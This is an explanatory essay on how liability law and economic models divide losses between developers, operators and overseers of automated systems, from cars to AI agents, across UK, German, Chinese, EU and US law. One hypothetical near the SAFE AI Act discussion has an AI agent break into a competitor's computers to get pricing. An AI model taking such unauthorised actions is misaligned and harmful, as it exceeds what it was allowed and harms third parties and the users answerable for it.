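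Suppose the law instead puts a third of every loss on the developer and two thirds on the operator, much as the jury divided fault in *Benavides*. Testing would reduce expected harm by $3,000, but it would save the developer only a third of that, $1,000, and cost $2,000. Close watching would save the operator $667 and cost $1,500. Neither takes care, and the total is again $5,000. Testing would pay for itself only if the developer bore more than two thirds of the loss. Punitive damages can raise the developer's liability above that level. With them, Tesla owes about 1.9 times the loss that the *Benavides* jury found.

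Under strict developer liability, the developer saves the full $3,000 by spending $2,000, so it invests and the total falls to $4,000.

A court could also hold the developer strictly liable unless the developer proves that the operator was negligent. If the court recognises that close watching isn't worth the effort here, it won't find the operator negligent for not doing it. The developer then stays liable and invests, for a total of $4,000. But if the court wrongly demands close watching, an operator who doesn't do it bears the whole loss. She would therefore watch closely, and the developer would still invest because it pays for the errors she misses. The total would be $5,100, worse than if nobody had taken any care. This is a realistic danger if jurors expect more of overseers than people can do.

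If she can catch 80%, however, full overseer liability and the fixed split both lead her to watch closely, which gives the lowest possible total of $3,500. Strict developer liability gives her no financial reason to watch closely, so the developer takes the more expensive precaution.

| Rule | Total if she can catch 60% | Total if she can catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer pays everything | $5,000 | $3,500 |
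| Developer pays one third, overseer two thirds | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Developer pays everything | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Developer pays unless overseer was negligent; court sets due care correctly | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| The same rule; court sets due care wrongly | $5,100 | $4,000 |

Strict liability with a negligence defence is the only rule here that can give the lowest total in both cases, but it requires courts to know what people can catch. Strict developer liability without the defence gives a total of $4,000 in both cases, at most $500 more than the best rule, and courts don't have to judge the overseer's care.

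### Can the price of the machine do the work?

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule like strict liability with a negligence defence. The operator or the victim bears the loss if negligent, and otherwise the manufacturer pays, whether or not the machine was defective. The paper argues that courts know too little to decide how much a company should have spent on safety research. A company that pays for the remaining accidents has a reason to work this out itself. However, the model assumes that courts do know how much care an operator should take, and in the crane example that assumption can be badly wrong.

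In Obidzinski and Oytana's model of an AI that advises a human, by contrast, the best rule is full liability for the user, provided she knows how accurate the AI is. The developer still has reason to take care because the user will pay more for a safer AI. An operator who can catch only 60% of errors and is liable for all accidents would pay up to $3,000 a month extra for the safer crane. The developer can supply it for $2,000 extra and does so, which brings the total to $4,000 even though the developer pays no damages.

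The result depends on buyers understanding the risk. If the operator thinks the ordinary crane errs in only 0.5% of months, she will pay at most $500 extra for the safer one, and the developer won't find it worth making. Obidzinski and Oytana find that when users overestimate an AI's accuracy, putting some of the liability on the manufacturer can help. Under some conditions, it even leads users to make more effort. But if the same bias makes users exaggerate how much an improvement is worth, the manufacturer can invest too much, so giving it a larger share of the liability does not always help.

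Guerra and colleagues doubt that operators can influence manufacturers in this way, though they think manufacturers can easily pass costs down to operators. Their doubt is probably justified for private drivers, who cannot test a car's software before buying. A hospital chain that tries out several AI tools on its own scans is much better placed to influence manufacturers.

### How much people use the machine

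Total harm also depends on how much people use the machine, or the level of activity. Even with the safer crane, each month of use costs $4,000 in testing and expected harm. If a month's work is worth only $3,000 to the operator, the crane should stand idle. But if she has already paid a fixed price for it and the developer bears the accident costs, she will use it anyway.

Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers charge for use. A machine can record its own hours or miles, and the manufacturer can add the expected damages to the fee. The operator would then pay $4,000 for each month of use, and would lease the crane only when the work was worth it. Negligence rules alone do not achieve this, because a careful user pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

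People around a machine may change their behaviour too. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models traffic in which human drivers choose how careful to be, a manufacturer chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and a lawmaker chooses how to divide losses. Human drivers could become less careful if they believed that automated cars had made the roads safer. The model covers only fully autonomous vehicles, because Di and colleagues considered driver assistance too hard to model without a better understanding of how people interact with it. The model is therefore less informative about overseers than about other road users.

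### Shavell's proposal to pay the state

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that ordinary strict liability fails when two cars collide. Suppose A and B are travelling in separate driverless cars and each suffers a $25,000 loss, so the accident costs society $50,000. If each must compensate the other, A pays $25,000 and receives $25,000 for his own loss, which leaves him $25,000 worse off, just as he would be with no liability.

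This affects what A is willing to spend on safety. In Shavell's example, A can pay $1,000 more for a car that reduces his expected number of accidents by 0.025. That prevents $1,250 of harm, so society would benefit. But A saves only $625 and doesn't buy it. He also travels too much, because he ignores half of the harm from each extra mile. Making manufacturers strictly liable does not solve the problem. They pass their costs on to buyers, who no longer worry about their own losses because the other car's manufacturer will pay for them.

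Shavell proposes that A and B each pay $25,000 to the state instead of to each other. Each then bears $50,000, the full cost of the accident, and has the right incentive to buy a safer car and travel less. They could cover their own losses with ordinary insurance.

The argument that strict liability achieves nothing does not apply to the crane, because the injured passer-by is not operating a machine that might injure someone else. Shavell accepts that conventional rules may work tolerably well when injurers and victims are different people. But making each party bear the whole cost could still be useful when control is shared. For example, the developer and the operator might each have to pay $1,000,000 after an accident, one to the victim and the other to the state. If the operator could catch only 60% of errors, the developer would invest and she would not watch closely, for a total cost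 of $4,000. If she could catch 80%, the developer could leave the precaution to her, because her own liability would give her a reason to watch, and the total cost would be $3,500. Courts would not need to decide how much care either should have taken.

The rule would work less well if the developer and the operator planned together. They would treat each accident as costing $2,000,000, and in the 80% case both would take care, for a total of $4,300. Shavell notes the same problem with his own proposal, and assumes that people who collide are strangers.

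Guerra and colleagues object that victims have no reason to sue if the money goes to the state. A and B would also save $50,000 between them by hiding the accident. Shavell expects driverless cars to record accidents automatically and wants the state to require reporting, but today's automatic crash reports miss too many accidents for this.

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility* called for a new compensation system that would still pay victims. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* describes its central idea as a fund for bodily injuries, financed by levies on manufacturers of highly automated vehicles. Whether the fund encouraged safety would depend on how the levies were set. A manufacturer could lower its payments by making its cars safer if the levies were based on its accident record, but not if it paid the same amount for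 every car it sold.

### Paying overseers to stay alert

Many overseers are employees, who respond more to their pay and working conditions than to the threat of a lawsuit. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that motivating employees to check an AI's work becomes more expensive as the AI improves, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An employee who accepts everything a reliable AI produces will nearly always be right, so rewarding correct results gives employees little reason to check.

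Suppose the crane's overseer is an employee who can catch 80% of errors by watching closely, and her employer pays a bonus for every month without an accident. Close watching raises the chance of such a month from 99.5% to 99.8%. To make her $1,500 effort worthwhile, the bonus would have to be $500,000 a month, or $1,250,000 with the safer crane. Fining her for accidents would cost the employer much less, but few employees could pay a fine that large.

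Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this problem affects every payment scheme based only on how often the overseer's final answers are correct. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy and the overseer is risk-neutral, the payment needed to sustain her effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes may slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

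Their remedy is to plant errors and pay the overseer a bonus for catching them. In the simplest version of their model, the overseer's effort equals ρ × b, where ρ is the share of tasks with a planted error and b is the bonus, so it does not depend on the AI's real error rate. In the crane example, if the employer showed the overseer one simulated error a month, a $5,000 bonus for catching it would be enough to make her watch closely, because doing so would raise her chance of earning it by 30 percentage points. She would earn an average of $4,000 a month in bonuses, however reliable the crane was.

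Planting errors is easier with scans, documents or an AI agent's proposals than with a moving car, where a planted error could kill someone. It works only if overseers cannot tell planted errors from real ones.

Bastani and Cachon point out that an organisation might respond in other ways, such as delaying a better AI, running it without real oversight, or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. They recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

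Holding the deployer liable could make it willing to spend more on checking. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a deployer can afford human checking of a task only if it costs less than the deployer's budget for checking. Strict liability, warranties and insurance premiums all raise that budget. But more checking can be a waste of money, whoever pays for it, as when the crane's overseer watches closely but can catch only 60% of errors.

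### Overseers who cannot pay

Liability gives people little reason to take care if they could never pay the damages. Suppose the operator is liable for everything, has only $100,000, and can catch 80% of errors by watching closely. Doing so reduces her expected payments by $300 a month but costs her $1,500 a month. She would need at least $500,000 at stake for close watching to be worthwhile.

*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) summarises a solution that the economists Hay and Spier proposed in 2005. The user should pay as much of the loss as they can, and the manufacturer should pay the rest. In the example, the developer would owe $900,000 after each accident. Testing would then save the developer $2,700 a month and cost it $2,000, so it would pay for the testing, and the total monthly cost would fall from $5,000 to $4,000.

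A negligence defence is risky when overseers have little money. The operator with $100,000 would still not watch closely, since being negligent would cost her only $500 a month on average. The developer could escape liability by proving her negligence, so it would have no reason to invest either. Joint and several liability avoids this problem if the developer is also legally at fault, because the victim can then collect the operator's share from the developer.

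### Insurance

Insurance can compensate victims when an overseer can't afford to, but it can also remove her reason to take care. If she pays a flat premium of $5,000 a month, she makes all the effort of watching closely and her insurer gets the benefit. An insurer that could see how closely she watched could make the effort worthwhile by offering to cut the premium to $2,000 if she watched closely. It could instead make her pay the first $500,000 of any loss, though few overseers could afford that.

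Shavell thinks liability insurance would do little harm under his proposal, because insurers can easily observe a car's mileage and safety features. That is reasonable when the passengers have nothing to do, but in a shared-control system the insurer also needs to know whether the overseer is paying attention. Driver-monitoring cameras could provide this information, but Ford's missed a phone held near the top of the steering wheel, so a discount based on such data could reward drivers who hold their phones there.

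### Contracts that move the loss

A developer that is strictly liable to victims may use its contract to make the deployer reimburse it. In the crane example, the operator would then bear the loss even though the law makes the developer liable. This is harmless if she understands the risk and can bargain for a safer crane. But most people who buy a car or subscribe to an AI agent cannot negotiate the terms, and few read them. Utah avoids part of the problem in its acne pilot by stopping Nolla from broadly disclaiming liability.

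Contracts can also strengthen incentives. A buyer cannot tell from an AI's output whether its human overseers could catch a mistake. According to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a provider can prove this only by promising to pay if things go wrong. A careless provider would find it too expensive to match a large enough promise.

However, courts may refuse to enforce a payment far larger than the actual loss unless the clause protects a legitimate interest. Bauer argues that this can become circular. If courts enforce only small payments, careless providers can make the same promises as careful ones, so no market for proven oversight develops, and without that market there is no legitimate interest to justify larger payments. The argument is a mathematical model, so it shows how this could happen but not whether it has happened in any market.

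Sharing losses can also change what a developer tells an overseer. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a provider whose algorithm gives each case a score. A human makes the final decision, can pay for a closer review, and shares the cost of mistakes with the provider. The provider does best by designing its advice to influence when the human pays for a review, even if this means withholding detail. It can give the same advice on cases that the human, without a review, would have decided differently from each other. A developer with a financial stake in the outcome may therefore give an overseer less information than the overseer could use.

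### Control of the evidence

Strict liability has less effect if victims often cannot prove what happened. The crane's developer invests in testing only if it expects to pay for more than two thirds of the harm. If missing data caused half of all claims to fail, testing would save the developer only $1,500 a month, so it would not spend the $2,000.

Under the rule Guerra and colleagues propose, manufacturers would have a reason to record what operators do, because they could escape liability by proving an operator negligent, but they would have less reason to record their own machines' mistakes. In *Benavides*, Tesla had a detailed record of the driver's earlier lapses, but the claimants themselves had to recover data from the seconds before the crash.

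*Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a liability framework for people and AI agents working together, argues that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. A court could presume that lost data would have helped the victim, so that the developer would gain nothing by losing it. This would sometimes be unfair, because a crash can destroy records through nobody's fault, as happened when Heath Miller's Tesla caught fire. But the developer, unlike the victim, can guard against such losses by sending copies of the data elsewhere.

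### Deferring and delegating to avoid blame

A rule can also lead overseers to take precautions that protect only themselves. In the 2025 radiology experiment, participants were harsher on a radiologist who missed a brain bleed if the AI had found it. A radiologist who expects jurors to react like this has a reason to follow up every mark the AI makes, to avoid a lawsuit. The patient then bears the cost and worry of any unnecessary tests. Overseers who defer in this way also stop doing part of their job, which is to correct the AI's false alarms.

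We have better evidence that this incentive exists than that people act on it. Obidzinski and Oytana cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues suggesting that radiologists underuse AI predictions, whereas defensive deference would lead to overuse. They also cite research on child-protection workers who changed their decisions when they had an algorithm but were not significantly biased for or against it. Liability may matter more to doctors whose hospitals record every disagreement with the AI.

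People can also try to avoid blame by letting an AI choose the method. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, participants saw a user as much less of a cause of a bank hack if the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen how to get it. A manager who wants a result but not the responsibility therefore has a reason to give an agent a vague goal and not ask how it will achieve it. The experiment measured how observers judge such a user, so it doesn't show how many managers would do this.

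An AI may still protect an employee from blame less than a human colleague would. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when the other member was an AI. The bigger danger may arise when an organisation delegates a task to an AI and appoints an employee to approve its work, because the organisation gets most of the benefit while the employee is the obvious person to blame.

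If deployers had to pay for the AI's mistakes however they worded its instructions, they would no longer gain financially from vague instructions, though such instructions could still benefit a manager's reputation.

### Would developer liability delay safer technology?

The main objection to heavy developer liability is that it could keep safer machines off the market. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) describes manufacturers' fear of liability as one of the greatest obstacles to deploying autonomous vehicles sooner, and concludes that the fear is justified. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its brief supporting Tesla in *Benavides*, calls large verdicts over obvious human error an "innovation tax". The Chamber represents businesses that such verdicts could affect, and its brief predicts how companies will respond without measuring their past behavior.

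Obidzinski and Oytana's 2024 paper uses an invented example to show how the objection could be correct. A company can sell a basic AI that requires the user to intervene in 60% of situations, or an advanced one that requires her to intervene in 20%. Each intervention costs the user 40. The expected harm from an intervention is 10 without AI, 20 with the basic version and 30 with the advanced one, because users pay less attention as the AI does more. Developing the basic version costs 5, and developing the advanced one costs 25. The total cost is 50 without AI, 41 with the basic version and 39 with the advanced one.

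A quarter of users do not realise that their own inattention could cause harm. Without liability, the company earns more from the basic version. If it is strictly liable and sells to everyone, it earns 1 on the advanced version and loses 1 on the basic one, so liability encourages it to sell the advanced version.

But the company can earn 2 by raising the price of the advanced version. Only the users who understand the risk will pay more, because they know the company would take over their liability for accidents. The other quarter of users go without AI, which is the most costly option for society. On the same numbers, the company would earn even more, 5.5, by selling the basic version at a high price. The total cost would then be 44.5, compared with 41 if the company had no liability.

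Guerra and colleagues expect the opposite effect. In their model, a manufacturer that pays for the remaining accidents can sell a safer machine more cheaply, because it expects to pay less in damages. Unsafe machines become expensive and disappear from the market. The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about competition. Guerra and colleagues assume that rivals force prices down to cost, whereas the company in Obidzinski and Oytana's model can choose its price and give up some customers.

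Product decisions are hard to attribute to liability. BMW and Mercedes-Benz both retreated from Level 3, but reportedly because of its cost and limited usefulness. Tesla still sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after the *Benavides* verdict, but that system leaves the driver with the duty to supervise, and a company worried about liability might prefer it to a system in which the car is clearly in control.

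The objection is strongest when the law treats a machine more strictly than the human it would replace. Suppose a human driver causes $3,000 of harm a year on average and is legally at fault for half of it. An automated car causes $2,000, and its developer must pay for all of it. Liability adds $1,500 a year to the cost of driving yourself and $2,000 to the cost of using the automated car, even though the automated car does a third less harm. Some people would keep driving themselves because the law had made the safer option more expensive.

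Reducing the developer's liability would fix the comparison, but it would also weaken the developer's reason to make the car even safer. Making human drivers pay for all the harm they cause would fix it without weakening that reason. Shavell notes that if conventional drivers are liable only when at fault and owners of autonomous cars are strictly liable, conventional drivers will drive too much. He would in principle apply strict liability to both, although drivers of older cars could more easily hide their accidents.

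## Which allocation rules have legislatures chosen?

Most legislatures have dealt with shared control one product at a time, usually starting with cars. Their laws differ mainly in who pays before anyone has determined who was at fault. In some countries an insurer pays first, while in others the victim has to find a defendant and prove a case. Several of the newest laws had not fully taken effect by early December 2026.

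### Relieving the human while the system drives

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new role for the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge". Under section 46, someone has this role if an authorised self-driving feature is on and they are in a position to control the car but are not doing so. Section 47 gives them immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, so they commit no offence if it runs a red light.

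The immunity does not cover driver assistance. Under Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car can be authorised only if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally", in the places and circumstances its maker intends. A car does not count as travelling autonomously if a person is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A driver using a Level 2 system like Autopilot would therefore have no more protection than any other driver. The immunity also does not cover the driver's own condition and qualifications, so police could still charge a user-in-charge with being drunk.

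The Act handles the handoff with "transition demands", which require the user to take over within a set period. The car must give the user enough time, keep driving safely in the meantime, and be able to cope if the user does not respond. The user loses the immunity when the period ends. Someone who takes over keeps some protection from prosecution for what follows if the system's earlier driving led to it and their own driving since then has been careful and competent. For example, if the system hands over control when the car is already too close to a lorry, a driver who brakes promptly and still hits it has committed no offence, but one who finishes a text message before braking may have. The British rule can therefore take account of how much time the driver had, unlike the fixed period without fault that Widen and Koopman propose.

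Responsibility for the driving passes to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity". Every authorised car must have one, and a public register will list them, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm SHMA. The government can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and it is a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information. But the company is not prosecuted for careless driving in the user's place, so the Act mostly replaces prosecuting a person after a crash with regulating a company before and after it.

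39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the safety standard that authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* points out that much of the detail still depends on regulations. The immunity did not take effect when the Act was passed in May 2024, and the government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

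An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove negligence or a defect in the car. The insurer can then claim from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer must also compensate an injured user-in-charge, unless the accident happened entirely because the user negligently let the car start driving itself when it should not have.

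### Making the owner's insurer pay first

Germany reaches a similar result for most victims with a rule that predates automated driving. Under section 7 of its Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle, who is usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries that its operation causes. The only general exception is force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural event, and a software fault does not qualify. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which can seek a contribution from the manufacturer if a defect helped cause the accident.

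The driver is liable too, unless she can prove she was not at fault. Under German law, someone who switches on an automated driving function is still the driver. Since 2017 she has been allowed to turn her attention away from the traffic while the function is on, but she must be ready to take over. She must do so without delay if the car prompts her to, or if it should be obvious to her that the conditions for using the function are no longer met. A driver who ignores a burst tyre could therefore be at fault even if the car never prompted her to take over.

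The keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. A negligent driver or keeper can owe more under ordinary negligence law. Strict liability does not cover people injured while operating the vehicle themselves, so an injured driver has to claim from the manufacturer or rely on her own insurance.

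The statute also requires cars with automated driving functions to record when control changes between the human and the system, when the system asks the driver to take over and when it has a technical fault. After an accident, the keeper must make these data available to people who need them for a claim. This record could show whether the system was on, which Micah Lee's passengers could not prove in California, but it would not show why the system steered into a barrier.

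China's national Road Traffic Safety Law was written for human drivers. Compulsory insurance pays first, up to a limit, and liability for the rest usually depends on fault. Rules for automated driving have come mainly from cities and pilot schemes. Under a Shenzhen regulation in force since August 2022, if the car is at fault in an accident and has a driver, the driver is liable. If the car is fully autonomous and has no driver, its owner or manager is liable. Whoever pays can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if the car was defective.

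A national notice of November 2023 on Level 3 and Level 4 pilots works in much the same way. The organisation using the car pays whatever insurance does not cover and can then claim from others who were responsible. In December 2025 the industry ministry conditionally approved the first two Level 3 models for particular roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

In China, the driver of a car with a Level 2 system remains responsible throughout. The ministry has used product rules, rather than liability, to put pressure on manufacturers. In April 2025 it told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do, and in September it published a draft safety standard that would require Level 2 cars to check whether the driver is paying attention. These measures might prevent some drivers from failing to intervene, but they do not change who pays when a driver does fail.

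### Making it easier to claim against developers

A victim who sues a developer usually has trouble proving what went wrong inside the machine. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), makes proving it easier. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A car sold earlier normally stays under the 1985 rules.

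Liability is strict, but the claimant still has to prove harm, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and whether it keeps learning after sale. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise later from its software updates, or from its failure to provide updates needed for safety. These rules would have weakened Matthias's argument about the self-adjusting lift, at least where a lift injures someone.

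Articles 9 and 10 help claimants prove their case. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.

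The directive goes further in technically complex cases. Suppose a pedestrian obtains the logs of the car that hit her, but even experts struggle to explain why its neural network did not recognise her. If proof remains excessively difficult, she needs to show only that the car was likely to be defective, or that the defect was likely to have caused her injury, and the court then presumes whichever point she has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

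Article 13's rule on third parties matters most for shared control. A manufacturer's liability to a victim does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. If the Key Largo crash had happened under the directive and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the two bystanders all of their compensation instead of 33%. It could then have tried to recover part of the money from McGee under national law. But if an inattentive driver is the victim, a court can reduce or refuse her compensation.

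The directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company cannot claim under the directive. Neither can a job applicant who suffers only discrimination.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of these other claims. Claimants would still have had to show that a developer or user was at fault, but if the fault had probably influenced what the AI did, the court could have presumed a causal link between the fault and the AI's behavior. Claimants could also have asked for evidence about high-risk AI systems.

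The proposal did not cover harm from a human decision that an AI had only informed. A patient whose doctor followed bad AI advice would therefore have gained little, but an applicant whom a hiring program rejected automatically might have benefited. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal and, according to Law360's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*, withdrew it on 11 February 2025. Negligence claims involving AI therefore still depend on each member state's own law.

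California chose a much narrower measure, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's sponsor was worried about chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. But the section also covers a driver or a doctor who used an AI.

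Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Tesla, for example, could argue in California that an inattentive driver was the sole cause of a crash. A developer could also argue that it could not have foreseen what its AI did, but this is close to the argument the law forbids, and judges will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

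AB 316 may change little in practice, because courts already had little reason to accept the defence it forbids. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill sets out the state's general negligence rule, which already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The bill mainly saves claimants from having to argue against the defence.

### Duties on overseers and deployers

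The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design and use AI, but does not give victims a right to compensation. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

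Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. These duties fall on the organisation, so an employer could not meet them just by telling an untrained employee to check everything. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

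These articles cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, as well as AI in many regulated products. They do not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety rules. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Once the duties apply, a breach could still affect a civil claim. Suppose an AI-controlled factory machine covered by Article 14 injures a worker. If an overseer had no usable way to stop the machine, the worker could argue that it did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries. If the court agreed, it would presume under the Product Liability Directive that the machine was defective. The worker would still have to prove causation or qualify for a separate presumption of causation. The developer could reply,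 for example, that a stop button would have made no difference because the overseer was asleep.

That presumption does not help a claimant against a deployer that has broken Article 26, because the directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. The claimant would have to use national law. In Germany, breaking a statute that is meant to protect individuals can make someone liable for the harm, but courts would need to decide whether Article 26 is such a statute. Elsewhere, a judge could treat the breach as evidence of negligence. A deployer that had met every duty could cite its compliance in its defence, even though Green's evidence suggests that trained overseers still miss many errors.

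### Bills that would protect developers

In January 2026, a Florida senator, Tom Leek, proposed to move most of the loss away from the makers of driver-assistance and automated driving systems. The Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026) covered Level 2 and above. A claimant would have had no claim over such a system's design, warnings or performance unless she could prove one of four things by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil claims normally require:

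- A manufacturing defect in the system's hardware, which was already known, directly caused the harm.
- The system broke a federal safety standard for such systems.
- The system was operating outside the conditions it was designed for. This exception did not apply to Level 1 or Level 2.
- The company committed fraud or intentionally concealed a known and unreasonably dangerous defect.

Most of the *Benavides* claimants' case would have failed because it fell outside these exceptions. The exception for unsuitable conditions did not cover Level 2 systems like Autopilot, and no exception covered weak monitoring or poor warnings alone. Claimants in a similar case would have had to prove fraud, deliberate concealment or a breach of a federal standard. Punitive damages would have required fraud or concealment, and a company could have avoided them by showing that its design matched the best technical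 knowledge of the time.

Under the bill, bystanders could have sought compensation only from the driver, who could rarely pay for a death or serious injury. The driver might also have asked the jury to assign some of the fault to the protected developer. Florida normally makes each party pay only its own share, so bystanders could have been unable to collect the developer's share from anyone.

SB 1616 died in the Senate's Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, according to the Florida Senate. Electrek notes that Leek could refile the bill and is tentatively in line to lead the Senate after the 2030 elections.

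Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a different exchange for AI in general. Her federal RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give some developers immunity from civil claims if they disclosed how they had trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Professionals who used the AI would remain liable. Disclosure could help a doctor judge when to trust a tool, but she would bear more of the loss if she misjudged it.

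### Bills that would make developers pay

Other proposals in Congress would increase developers' liability. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act, which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

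This would matter most for AI agents. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find out what a competitor charges, and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers. At present, the competitor would have to prove carelessness or a defect. Under the draft, the competitor could claim from the developer because the model did something unintended.

The hard case is a missed intervention in which the employee approved the break-in without reading the request. The developer would argue that the employee intended the break-in because they approved it. If courts accepted this, a developer could avoid liability by asking for more approvals, even though Anthropic's experience suggests that users grant nearly all of them. A rule based on whether the user understood and wanted the action would be closer to Hart and Honoré's principle.

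The draft also includes civil penalties, which punish a developer without compensating its victims, and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections under the proposal, which Jacobs describes as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

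Lori Trahan, another House Democrat, released a narrower draft in October 2026. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill, deals with developers and deployers separately. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a deployer may have to pay in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and then try to recover the money from the developer. An injured customer might then be able to claim from a local company instead of a foreign developer. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to unreasonably limit their liability to deployers. None of these federal proposals was law in early December 2026.

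### One missed intervention under three laws

Suppose a woman buys a car in 2028 with a Level 3 system that is legal where she lives, and that Britain has brought its 2024 Act fully into force by then. While the system is driving on a motorway, it fails to recognise a stationary van and does not ask her to take over. She is reading her email when the car hits the van, whose driver suffers a loss of 1 million in local currency.

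In Britain, the woman's insurer pays the van's driver the full amount, and he does not have to prove a defect. The insurer can then claim from the manufacturer, but it has to show that the car was defective or the manufacturer was negligent. The EU's new presumptions do not apply in Britain. The woman is immune from a charge of careless driving because the car never issued a transition demand.

In Germany, the van's driver can also claim the full amount from the woman's insurer, because the woman is the keeper of the car. The insurer can then seek a contribution from the manufacturer. When it takes over the victim's claim, it can use the new directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions, because the car was marketed after 9 December 2026. The woman would be at fault only if it should have been obvious to her that she needed to take over. Reading email was not negligent in itself if the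 system's approved use allowed it.

In California, nobody has to pay until the victim settles or wins. He would probably sue the woman for negligence and the manufacturer for a defective design, and AB 316 would stop both from arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. Suppose $600,000 of his loss is for medical bills and lost earnings and $400,000 is for pain and suffering, and a jury finds the manufacturer 70% at fault and the woman 30%. Under California law, each is liable for the full $600,000 but only for their own share of the $400,000. He could collect up to $880,000 from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover the $180,000 above its 70% share from the woman. If she had $30,000 of insurance and no other money, he would receive $910,000 in total.

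| | Who pays the van's driver first | Who can recover from whom | If the car had only driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, with the 2024 Act in force | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | The insurer from the manufacturer | The insurer pays if the driver was negligent |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | The insurer from the manufacturer | The keeper's insurer still pays without proof of fault |
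| California | Whichever defendant settles or loses | A defendant that pays more than its share from the other | The same rules apply, but the driver's share is probably larger |

The last column shows how much Britain's law depends on whether a system counts as driver assistance or automated driving. With a Level 2 system, the woman would have no immunity, and the van's driver would have to prove she was negligent. In Germany, the victim would not have to prove negligence with either kind of system.

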